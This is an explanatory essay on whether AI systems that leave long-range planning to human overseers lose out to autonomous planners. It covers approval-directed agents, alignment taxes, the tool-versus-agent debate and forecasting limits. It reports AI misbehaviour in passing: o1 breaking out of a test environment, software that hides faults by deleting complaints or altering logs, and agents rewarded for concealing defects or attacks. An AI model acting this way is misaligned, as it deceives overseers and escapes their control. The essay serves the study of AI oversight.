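# The competitiveness cost of leaving long-range planning to human overseers

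## What it means to leave long-range planning to a human

Leaving long-range planning to human overseers is a proposal for making capable AI systems safer. The AI does short pieces of work, and an overseer (a person or a group, possibly with AI tools to help) decides where the work is heading. Long-range planning here means choosing a course of action whose success nobody can judge until well after its first steps. The usual objection is that the arrangement is uncompetitive. An AI agent that makes its own plans may act faster, plan better or cost less to train, and companies and armed forces with rivals would then hand the planning over to it despite the risk. The size of this disadvantage matters because the arrangement can't make AI safer if its users abandon it under competitive pressure.

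### One product launch under four arrangements

Suppose a firm that makes hearing aids wants a new model on sale in two years. Somebody has to choose a chip supplier, decide which country's regulator to approach first, and hire a sales force months before the model is ready. The firm won't know whether those choices were sound until it sees the sales figures, and by then they will be expensive to reverse.

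In the most familiar arrangement, the firm's product director writes the plan herself. She decides to seek approval in the United States first and to sell through clinics, and she gives the AI tasks such as drafting the supplier contract, summarising the regulator's rules and finding the fault in the test software. The AI may do each task better than anyone at the firm, but it has no say in which task comes next.

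The director could instead ask the AI for plans and pick one. It might return six, each with a budget and a sales forecast, and she might choose the fourth after removing a step she thinks is too risky. The AI now supplies the ideas, and she decides which to use. She can adopt a plan she would never have thought of, provided she can recognise it as good.

Under stepwise approval, nobody needs to write down a complete plan. The AI proposes actions, such as signing a three-year contract with one chip maker, and the director rates each by how much she expects it to help the launch two years later. The AI takes the highest-rated action, then repeats the process for the next choice. The director guides the launch through her forecasts, even though she may never consider more than one step at a time.

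Finally, she can give the AI a goal, say forty thousand units sold in the first year, and leave it alone. It makes a plan, finds in month seven that the chip maker is running late, switches supplier, drops the clinics and sells online. An AI used this way is an autonomous planner. The other arrangements are all human-planned systems, but the director does less of the planning in each, going from inventing the plan to choosing it to judging it piece by piece.

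Engineers have graded automation in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. The scale commonly used for today's AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted. A consultant can ask for changes to the agent's plan but cannot take over the work, and an observer has only an off-switch.

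The approver on this scale is different from the director who approves each step of the launch, though the two are easily confused. In the example that Feng and colleagues work through, the agent drafts a plan and displays it for transparency, without asking for comments. It comes back to the user only when it hits an obstacle or needs a password or a signature on something consequential. A director in that position could sign every contract in the launch without considering whether it helps the launch. She would be reviewing steps that the AI had planned. Stepwise approval is a form of human planning because the overseer's rating of each step includes her own forecast of where it leads.

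Feng and colleagues also argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very able model can still be built to consult its user before every action. This lets us ask what a firm gives up by running the same model under different arrangements. They don't specify where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins, and there is probably no sharp line, since drafting the supplier contract also takes some planning. One workable test is whether the overseer can check a piece of work before committing to the next, but this gets harder to apply as the pieces grow. If the AI is asked to "run the clinic trials" and they last five months, it ends up doing a good part of the planning for the two-year plan.

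### Hugh and Arthur

The stepwise version has had the most theoretical attention, largely because of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes it using a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

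Arthur picks the action *a* that maximises E[H(*a*)], where H(*a*) is the rating Hugh would give *a* after long thought. A goal-directed agent picks the *a* that maximises E[U(*o*) | *a*], where U scores the eventual outcome *o*. The goal-directed agent therefore has to predict what its action will lead to in the world, while Arthur predicts Hugh's opinion and leaves Hugh to work out what the action will lead to.

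Hugh seldom has to rate an action himself. In Christiano's simplest version, Arthur asks a question-answering system how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a harder version, Arthur has to learn Hugh's approval from examples, and Hugh supplies a real rating now and then to keep the predictions accurate.

How Hugh rates actions matters as much as whether he rates them. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by penalizing a collapse heavily and unnecessary caution only lightly. For example, Arthur would take the detour if it earned 0.995 whether or not the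 bridge would collapse. Alternatively, Hugh can rate each action by what Arthur knew when he took it. The director faces the same problem with the sole-supplier contract, because her ratings have to reflect how bad the bad outcomes would be, and judging that is a large part of planning.

Christiano concedes that the main weakness is that Arthur's decisions are limited by the lower of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, since Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think good after study, so he would pass up a winning move that Hugh would still take for a blunder, even though an ideal player would make it. In the extreme case where Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, he does what Hugh would have told him to do.

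The Arbital essay offers several reasons why Hugh might want Arthur anyway:

- Because the ratings are hypothetical, Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once and spend his actual time on something else.
- The imagined Hugh can think about each decision for longer than any real manager could afford.
- He can judge at a very fine grain. Instead of rating a chess program's final move he can rate its choices about which lines to explore, and a system that makes billions of such choices a second could end up much smarter than he is.
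- He can have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight.
- His abilities can grow along with Arthur's, with each Arthur helping to oversee a more capable successor.

Sparing Hugh's time lets the system use his judgement more efficiently but does not improve it. Fine-grained rating could make the whole system better than Hugh, but only if good small steps add up to a good whole, which is easier to believe of a search through chess positions than of a two-year product launch. The proposal depends most on growing Hugh and Arthur together. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes how a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter again, until the available technology limits the system. In practice, Hugh would consult one copy of Arthur while rating the proposals of another. Each round works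 only if the current overseer can tell real improvements from apparent ones. Christiano listed the usefulness of approval-directed agents, compared with goal-directed ones, among his three biggest concerns, and called himself "cautiously optimistic" about it.

In another essay on Arbital, Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with two similar kinds under the name act-based agents. One imitates what the user would tell it to do, and the other infers which action the user would prefer. All of them serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, and they share the drawback that "they only have as much foresight as the user". He adds that this is in some sense why they are robust.

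It also means that users must be wise, and Christiano thinks they need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He considers this less demanding than it sounds, because users can get help from other act-based agents or delegate the judging to people they trust. They can also work more slowly than the AI. Christiano is content if a person takes a few days to make or evaluate a decision that an AI can make in a few seconds. That seems reasonable as a safety standard, though a firm with a fast competitor may find the delay hard to accept. Christiano intended actual humans to stay involved at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote, and he saw little point in planning further ahead than that.

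A more recent restatement is less hopeful about the overseer's limits. In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes likes the idea of approval-directed agents but rejects Christiano's method for building them, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). He points out that a person considers several plans a second in everyday life, or millions a year, and that useful AI labour would involve billions or trillions. Human raters could not keep up, so a learned copy of the overseer would have to rate plans inside the AI's own thinking. That copy would have only the overseer's knowledge. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology might think of an approach based on concepts the overseer doesn't understand, and the copy would then be unable to give a useful rating. Byrnes does not claim to know whether there is a way around this.

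### Why accept the limit

People accept a planner with limited foresight for the sake of safety. Training that rewards an agent for distant results strengthens whatever behaviour produced them, including behaviour the overseer would have refused, such as hiding a defect from the regulator if that sells more hearing aids. Rewarding only steps that the overseer expects to turn out well removes much of that pressure, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this reasoning in *MONA*. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, and that tests would probably fail to reveal it in sufficiently capable ones. They wanted governments to forbid developers to build such agents. Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail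 more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur will be lackadaisical, whereas a badly specified goal could make Arthur his opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, objected that a system trained to predict human approval might learn a distorted rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximises some utility function, and then do something irreversible because of it. Christiano replied on Arbital that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, and that it takes very little understanding of people to guess that they do not approve of being killed. His reply is persuasive about gross errors, but less so about harmful steps that look fine to the overseer.

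### How to count the cost

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time given up by choosing a safer design over the best less safe alternative. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax the safe version is useless and the choice is between an unsafe system and no system. The entry also reports Christiano's view that, between these extremes, companies and governments can be willing to accept the tax or researchers can reduce it.

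In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the tax further into lost performance, the effort and expense of aligning a model, and the time it takes to align a newly pretrained model well enough to release. These categories don't quite fit human planning, because a developer can spread the expense of aligning a model over all of its users, whereas the director has to spend hours on every launch.

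*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) introduced the division that is more useful for comparing whole designs. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Shortly before, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had proposed a split into performance, cost and date. Hubinger does not treat competitiveness as separate from safety, noting that doing nothing is safe in itself but leaves the world as exposed as it was.

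A design can be competitive to train and still perform worse than its rivals. One proposal Hubinger examines trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, then repeats the process with the improved model. He thinks the training could be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. Performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need flashes of insight that no hierarchy of people consulting one another could reproduce, the finished system will fall short even if its training was competitive. The same doubt applies to the hearing-aid launch, where the director has to divide two years of work into pieces she can understand.

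Leaving long-range planning to a human could reduce competitiveness in three ways. Decisions may come more slowly. If a chip maker announces a delay on Friday evening, a rival's autonomous planner could have a new schedule by midnight, while a human director might not read the news until Monday. Plans may also be worse, because the director rejects a better option or never thinks of it. Finally, training may be weaker if developers who want the AI to rely on an overseer's foresight stop training it on the outcomes of long projects. Slow decisions and poor plans reduce performance competitiveness. Weaker training can hurt both cost and performance, since an overseer's forecasts cost money to collect and a model that has never learned from distant results may be less capable.

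The burden also depends on the arrangement. A director who writes her own plans can use a model however its developer trained it, but planning takes her hours and the plans may be worse. If she picks among the AI's plans, she saves the drafting time but still has to tell a good plan from one that only looks good. A learned copy of her judgement could approve each step at machine speed, but the outcome would then depend almost entirely on how well the copy predicts her and how good her judgement was in the first place.

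## The case that human-planned systems fall behind

Some writers on AI risk expect human-planned systems to lose wherever they compete with autonomous planners. Their case began as a reply to a simpler safety proposal called tool AI. The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces that idea to a 2011 discussion involving Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to take it. He pointed out that a tool and an agent can begin by calculating which action scores highest, but the tool then shows the answer to its user, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that most software already let programmers separate the calculation from the action, and that a very capable AI running as a tool would be extraordinarily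 useful and far safer.

Branwen replies that agents will be both more intelligent than tools and better at taking action, so people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. But Karnofsky distinguished AIs that advise from AIs that act, and a human-planned system can act extensively as long as the overseer decides where the work is heading. If the hearing-aid maker's AI negotiates the chip contract by itself, it is an agent by Karnofsky's standard, even though the product director wrote the two-year plan behind the contract. Only some of Branwen's evidence therefore counts against human planning, since the rest applies only to an AI that never acts.

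### Choosing the next step

Branwen's shortest argument is that an agent can do whatever a tool can. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so agents match tools where actions don't help and beat them where they do. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. The same reasoning extends to planning, since an autonomous planner can always stop and ask the director, and so need not do worse than a system that has to ask. This is hard to dispute as a claim about the best possible agent, but it doesn't show that a real agent would stop and ask when the director would want it to, which safety researchers doubt.

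A system that picks its own examples can learn far faster than one that can't. Suppose it must find the point on a line where one category changes to another, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It would need roughly a thousand examples picked at random. If it can choose, it tests the middle, discards half the line and repeats, and ten tests are enough because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. On toy problems like this one, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Branwen finds similar gains throughout machine learning. Attention mechanisms select the parts of an input that need more computation, some networks adjust how long they work on a problem, and automated searches design better networks than people do by hand.

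The benefits of these choices come quickly, though. A developer could let a model pick its own training examples and decide how long to think, and still leave the launch plan to the director. The gains are a good reason to build AIs that can act, but they offer little evidence about who should plan the firm's next two years.

His examples with distant rewards are more relevant. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, and Branwen counts it as a tool at that stage. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and learning from who won, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. Branwen also describes a robot arm learning to grip an object. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that studied only that collection would have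 nothing to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how far it gets and improve on it. The longer the chain of actions before the reward, the less likely a fixed set of records is to contain a good example. This makes it hard to make an AI good at long projects without training it on how long projects turn out. But a firm can't run a million two-year launches for practice, so the method that worked for Go would need a good simulation of the market, or skills that carry over from shorter tasks.

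The essay comes closest to a commercial test with YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of each recommendation. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar content. This is the company's own account of its product, and choosing a viewer's next few videos is very different from planning a product launch. Still, the business gained by rewarding a system for later results. The gain came from steering users, which is also what worries critics of such training.

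A recent version of the argument puts more weight on how training changes a model, whether or not anyone wants an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers can't get a docile tool just by wishing for one. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Because o1 showed initiative only within a single task, the incident is weak evidence that such a model would plan a launch well, but better evidence that a model assigned short tasks may not keep to them.

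### Waiting for the director

A person in the middle of a fast process limits how fast the whole can go. Branwen makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. This speedup cannot exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* gets. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

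The law matters more as AI improves. Suppose the hearing-aid launch takes 24 months, including two for the director's deliberations, and AI then makes the other 22 months of work ten times faster. The launch now takes 4.2 months, while a rival whose AI plans in negligible time finishes in 2.2. Removing the director would have saved 8 per cent of the schedule before the speed-up, and now saves 48 per cent. Branwen concludes that a firm may eventually do well to replace the human with an AI that is worse in many other respects, provided that it is fast or cheap enough. The example exaggerates the effect, however, because a regulator's review would not go ten times faster, and every step that stays slow makes the director's two months a smaller share of the schedule.

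Tallinn and Ngo make a more cautious version of the argument in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. They point out that complex work, such as running a company, requires an AI to act on its own judgement for long periods. Once its strategic decisions are better than people's, not having to consult anyone makes it faster than more closely supervised competitors. Before then, a firm that stops consulting its director gets faster but worse decisions, and may or may not come out ahead.

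Like Branwen, they use high-frequency trading as their example, but they add that it shows the effect only to a limited extent because trading algorithms choose from a narrow range of predefined actions. In the clearest case of humans being too slow, then, the machine does hardly any long-range planning. Trading at that speed is also risky. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily when its automated system went wrong. He finds this unsurprising, because no profitable firm in that business can keep many people in the loop, and without them it is hard to find the fault before the losses mount.

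A critic put the general objection to Christiano in an online discussion of act-based agents, which include approval-directed ones. The critic expected these agents to end up competing with fully autonomous AIs, and thought their dependence on humans would be a significant weakness in at least one crucial area, such as speed, creativity, several kinds of warfare, cooperation, self-improvement or space travel. Even if act-based agents turned out to be safe, the critic was not optimistic that their side would win in the long run.

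Christiano answered that he did not see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage against one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. He agreed that an agent trained to imitate people would be at such a disadvantage, at least by default. Ideally, developers would generate the necessary data in advance, so that the finished agent could run without human feedback. He was unsure whether this was possible, or whether it was necessary if users could tolerate an oversight overhead of less than 1 per cent.

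Christiano and the critic were partly measuring different things. Christiano was comparing ways of building an agent, and an approval-directed agent that predicts its overseer's ratings does not have to wait for her, so a small overhead is believable. The critic was thinking about contests in which one weakness could be fatal. A real overseer who takes a weekend to think about a contract might add well under 1 per cent to the budget and still lose the supplier to a rival. Christiano's answer works best when the system mostly predicts the human's judgments instead of waiting for them.

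### Plans the overseer cannot follow

The overseer's slowness would matter less if their judgement improved decisions enough to justify the delay. In advanced chess, where each player is a person working with a chess program, human judgement gradually lost its value. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, people who were not even grandmasters were leaving most of the play to the program, though they still contributed a great deal by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the program's openings before the game.

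The middle stage closely resembles the director choosing one of six launch plans, and it did not last. Chess is a poor guide to when the same change would come in business, because it has fixed rules and gives a clear result within hours, while the director may know things about her customers that appear in no data. The work people kept in chess was preparation, which they can do slowly before the clock starts. Still, the example shows that a person who only chooses among good options can make the result worse. Once the program's first choice is nearly always best, any departure from it is likely to be a mistake.

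Branwen adds that people lose the ability to check a system they rely on, much as drivers stop thinking about the route when they follow satellite navigation. If the director has approved two hundred of the AI's proposals and regretted none, she will probably read the next one less carefully. Her review then adds delay but little judgement, even though she is still called the planner.

A human overseer may be unable to recognize some good plans even when she reads every word, just as a winning chess move can look like a blunder to the person overseeing the AI that chose it. Christiano also gives the example of an AI that supports its design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument about physics. If overseers always refuse such designs, they permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do for them, while a rival who approves them has no such limit.

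In another discussion, Christiano conceded that this makes approval-directed agents uncompetitive by default. An AI trained on records of past launches might predict that launching in countries in a certain order sells more hearing aids, even though neither it nor anyone else can explain why to the director. If she rewards only the steps whose benefits she can foresee herself, the AI has no incentive to use its knowledge on her behalf.

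The obvious remedy is to let the overseer approve an action because similar actions have worked before. Christiano thinks people can't simply give up this kind of reasoning, but it brings back some of the danger that approval was supposed to remove. In his example, an AI is rewarded for protecting him whenever it looks as if nobody has attacked him. An action that only hides an attack then gets the same reward as one that stops it, and after a few successes it has a good record too. The overseer could escape this dilemma only if she knew everything relevant that the AI knows about its own action. Christiano calls giving her this knowledge informed oversight, and treats it as a problem his approach has to solve.

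Such a well-informed overseer would be expensive. Christiano replied that if consulting her costs ten times as much as running the AI, developers can ask her to rate fewer than one action in ten. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether. His questioner also worried that an AI may use its computing power to predict such an elaborate overseer and have less left for testing possible actions. A competitor with a simple target, such as units sold, could search through more plans in the same time.

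There is also reason to expect the AI's best plans to include more work for the AI. *Tools want to become agents* discusses a tool AI that is told to find the best plan within its controller's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. So the plan with the highest sales forecast may well begin with the director handing over purchasing and pricing to the AI. She could remove that step, as she could any other risky step, but she would knowingly be choosing a plan with a lower forecast.

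Nick Bostrom doubted that people who give up performance by using AI tools instead of agents would get much safety in return. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen quotes, he argues that a tool versatile enough to replace a very capable agent might need powerful internal search and planning processes, which could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He thought it would then be better to build an agent deliberately, so that programmers could see what it was aiming at.

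### One firm is enough

Autonomous planners can spread even if most people don't prefer them. Branwen expects some people to choose agents simply because people differ, and he calls the use of tool AIs a highly unstable equilibrium. Suppose nine of ten hearing-aid makers keep human planners and the tenth lets an AI plan. If the tenth brings out a better model every six months and the others need a year, it takes their customers. Each of the nine can then copy it or shrink. Either way, AI planning spreads through the market, although nine of the ten firms would have preferred to keep their directors in charge. This is selection in roughly the biological sense, and it works even if no manager decides that AI planning is a good idea.

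A firm might defect without noticing. Christiano's critic thought that some act-based agents would drift into full autonomy because their owners were careless. The director who stops reading proposals closely has already given the system some of that autonomy.

Christiano has described competition as, in a sense, the only reason AI alignment is a problem, since people who could opt out of the race could go slowly and understand what they were building. They can't opt out, because whoever develops technology faster gets a larger share of whatever nobody has claimed yet. He also guessed that without competition the problem might still be about a third as large, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. If that guess is roughly right, an agreement among rivals would relieve most of the pressure to move quickly, but not all of it.

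On this view, the demand for agents is broad as well as strong. Bostrom argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of work, changing too quickly, for anyone to write special software for each. Software that can learn new tasks by itself would have great advantages, but it would need to reason and plan in many fields. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) starts from the view that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force. He offers this as a reason for alarm, because agents with bad objectives would have an incentive to seek power over people, but it is also the reason a firm would want an agent. Neither point settles who should choose the plan, since developers can set an AI's autonomy separately from its capability.

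Even the people who make this case do not think the outcome is certain. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he insists that "the pressure will always be there". Tallinn and Ngo deny that fully autonomous AI is inevitable. They cite Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that AI races are partly self-fulfilling, because people race when they believe others are racing. As an alternative, they propose AI delegates, which make and carry out decisions on a person's behalf but have no lasting goals outside the tasks they receive. People would monitor and evaluate the delegates continuously, which Tallinn and Ngo acknowledge involves a tradeoff between safety and autonomy. Their compromise protects human planning only if people keep the delegated tasks small.

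### What has to be true

The case for expecting human-planned systems to fall behind depends on four premises:

- **AI plans better.** An autonomous planner has to make better long-range plans than an overseer who has AI help of her own. Beating an unaided person is not enough, since few firms would leave their director unaided.
- **Human planning time matters.** The hours or weeks that people spend on planning have to delay the work. If the director can think while a factory is being built or a regulator is reading the application, her time costs the firm little.
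- **Rivals can see the gap.** Better planning has to show up in sales, profits or victories soon enough for others to notice, and clearly enough that they don't put it down to luck. Long-range plans are slow to supply such evidence.
- **Those who see it delegate.** Firms and armed forces have to respond by giving the planning to AI. They could instead hire better overseers, press for rules that bind everyone, or accept a smaller share of the market.

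Either of the first two premises could create a gap on its own, since an AI could win by planning faster with equal judgement or by planning better at a human pace. The other two must hold in both cases, because the directors would stay in charge if nobody noticed the disadvantage or acted on it.

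## The case that the cost stays small

The director of the hearing-aid firm would have AI help, so an autonomous planner would have to plan better than she does with that help. Some researchers doubt that it would do much better. One group thinks the distant future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be much use. Another expects AI to have better ideas than people but thinks that people, with help, can recognise them.

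### A firm with a human chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive who employs AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Barak and Edelman expect AI engineers to outclass human ones, and they grant for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI able to carry out a strategy over several years. But they doubt that the all-AI firm would gain much from having such an AI.

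They call work short-term if somebody can judge the product on its own merits. Designing a bridge counts, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Driving a car and trading shares also count, so short-term AI covers much more than Karnofsky's tools. A strategy for raising a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

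They argue that AI could take control away from people only if AIs with long-term goals existed and were so much more useful, in several key fields, that any company or country using only short-term AI was at a severe disadvantage. Most of the essay argues against the claim that human-planned systems would fall behind in this way.

One firm's AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve a figure the chief executive cares about, such as market share. The other firm's AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy, which might have no short justification and no steps that show measurable progress. Barak and Edelman compare it to a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The only full explanation of that sacrifice is a tree of moves that grows exponentially with its depth.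 A board would have to follow such a strategy blindly to the end, because the benefits come only then. Barak and Edelman think boards would refuse, given how much people already disagree about whether a human chief executive is any good.

They also see little evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games. A reader commented beneath the essay that an AI needs to find only one that does, whereas the argument against them has to cover every case. That seems right, and the essay's reasons are rules of thumb. But a firm deciding whether to replace its director would want to know how often such strategies turn up, and it would learn little about that from one brilliant exception.

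### How far ahead a planner can see

The main reason to expect a small gap is that many real systems become unpredictable beyond some point in time. Weather forecasters with powerful computers do far better than anyone else over a few days, but their advantage fades over longer forecasts, until a complex model does no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting behaves similarly. They cite advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to spend effort on questions of middling difficulty. Simple rules are good enough for the easy ones, and even elaborate statistics do no better than chance on the hardest ones.

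A textbook model of chaos shows why better information brings diminishing returns. Suppose that small errors in a market forecast double every month. A planner whose starting information is ten times as accurate can forecast only about 3.3 months further ahead, because an error takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Another tenfold improvement adds only another 3.3 months. Markets don't meet the formal definition of a chaotic system, but they can be just as sensitive to small differences in starting conditions.

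How much this protects the director depends on the industry. If errors double every year instead of every month, the same tenfold improvement adds more than three years of foresight, which is longer than her launch. Even a few months' warning of a chip shortage could be very valuable. The model gives a reason to expect a limit on foresight but doesn't establish where that limit is.

One reply to the essay was that it misapplies chaos theory. Long weather forecasts drift towards an average because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of conditions. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries and are still far from any physical limit, so there is no fixed average for a forecast to drift towards. An AI could still out-plan people over long periods by building up resources and inventing things, even if it can't predict the details.

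Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as a complicated one, and a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. His critic replied that faster processes control slower ones, so a planner can start from the slow change it wants and work backwards to what it should do this month. In the hearing-aid example, the director doesn't need a superhuman AI to tell her that the population is ageing. But a simple rule won't help her choose which of forty research projects will produce a patent that her rivals need in ten years, and a better planner might choose much better. The critic's reply removes one reason to expect a limit on how much better planning can get, but it doesn't show that AI planners would be far better than people.

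### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman also draw on evidence about human careers. They reproduce average cognitive scores from Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. The conversion they give implies an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
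|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

One argument is that if leading a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, chief executives would score in the top 0.1 per cent on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. The heads of the largest firms average only 0.85 standard deviations above it. Doctors score higher and earn a third as much.

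The table shows that Swedish companies were not simply promoting the people with the best test results, but it can't establish that ability makes little difference to long-range planning, because boards choose on many things at once. Suppose they rank candidates on the total of sixteen unrelated, equally weighted traits, including cognitive ability, and hire only the top person in every thousand. Those hired would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean on the total but only 0.84 on each trait, almost exactly the figure for the largest firms, even though cognitive ability counted as much as any other trait.

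The scores also rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7. If running a larger company takes more long-range planning, this supports the opposite conclusion. The division of jobs into long-range and short-range is also open to question. Another reader objected that mathematicians can follow a research programme for decades, while many companies think mostly about the next quarter.

Christiano agreed with much of the essay but thought this was its weakest point. He added that chief executives rely on years of experience that no test measures, and that their high pay, if anything, suggests their ability has a large effect on how their firms do. The comparison also covers only the range of human ability, so the data on Swedish men can't show whether an AI well outside that range would be better at strategy than a Swedish chief executive.

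### When short tasks lead to longer horizons

Barak and Edelman expect an AI trained on short tasks to keep to them. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of text written by people. If it wrote "blah" over and over, the first few would be bad predictions, but after ten or so, each new "blah" would almost certainly be right. A model aiming for the best total score over a long text might do this. GPT-3 doesn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

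Christiano agrees that AI will probably be strongest at short, well-defined decisions. But he thinks developers could be pushed into training for longer horizons even if nobody wants an AI that plans. Suppose the hearing-aid firm has an AI write the software for its phone app. The firm can assess the code without running it, or run it and see what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually a much better test, but it also rewards code that hides its faults, for instance by deleting complaints or altering the logs.

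If the firm discovers the trick a month later, it can add the case to the training data as an example of what not to do. The AI may then learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that someone would notice within a month. In the second case, it has learned to consider what happens a month from now, and each later discovery can lengthen that horizon. Christiano put the chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques at 40 per cent, which he called a wild guess.

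Another participant in the discussion replied that a firm suffers when its software hides faults, so it has as much reason to prevent this as to prevent dishonesty in an employee. The answer was that firms would probably adopt an easy technical fix if one existed, but that without one, the firms most willing to take the risk would have an advantage, and others would tell themselves that somebody was going to take it anyway.

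The director could therefore be at a competitive disadvantage even if AI is no better than people at strategy. She would have to choose between judging short pieces of work on paper, which might leave her with worse software than her rivals, and training on later and later results.

### Barak's later view

The 2022 essay described reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since become a normal part of training language models. Barak now also works on alignment at OpenAI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expected AI to reach human-level technical ability within two to four years and to surpass people in a growing number of respects, though he thought the economic effects would take much longer. He still wanted people to write the rules and AI to follow them. His *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026)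 describes capabilities as growing exponentially but does not discuss whether AI would make a better strategist.

Barak keeps some of his earlier scepticism about long-range planning. In recent online comments, he advises safety researchers to look for work with a measurable effect within a few years, because the future beyond that is extremely uncertain. He also distrusts any argument for making things worse now so that they can be better later, which is roughly what the chess program does when it gives up its queen.

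But Barak's case for keeping people in charge now depends more on what people want. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak says in his comments that he doesn't want AIs to be dictators, even benevolent ones, and that how much autonomy to give them is a choice. If the goal were to maximise energy production as fast as possible, he writes, "it might make sense to just hand over control to the AIs", but he sees no need to make that the goal.

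This is hard to reconcile with the essay, though it isn't a retraction. If AI had little advantage in long-range strategy, even somebody who cared only about growth would gain little by handing over control, unless the gain came from speed. A society may be able to choose a goal other than growth, but the hearing-aid firm has less freedom to do so because it can lose its customers to a competitor that still puts growth first.

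### Judging plans and inventing them

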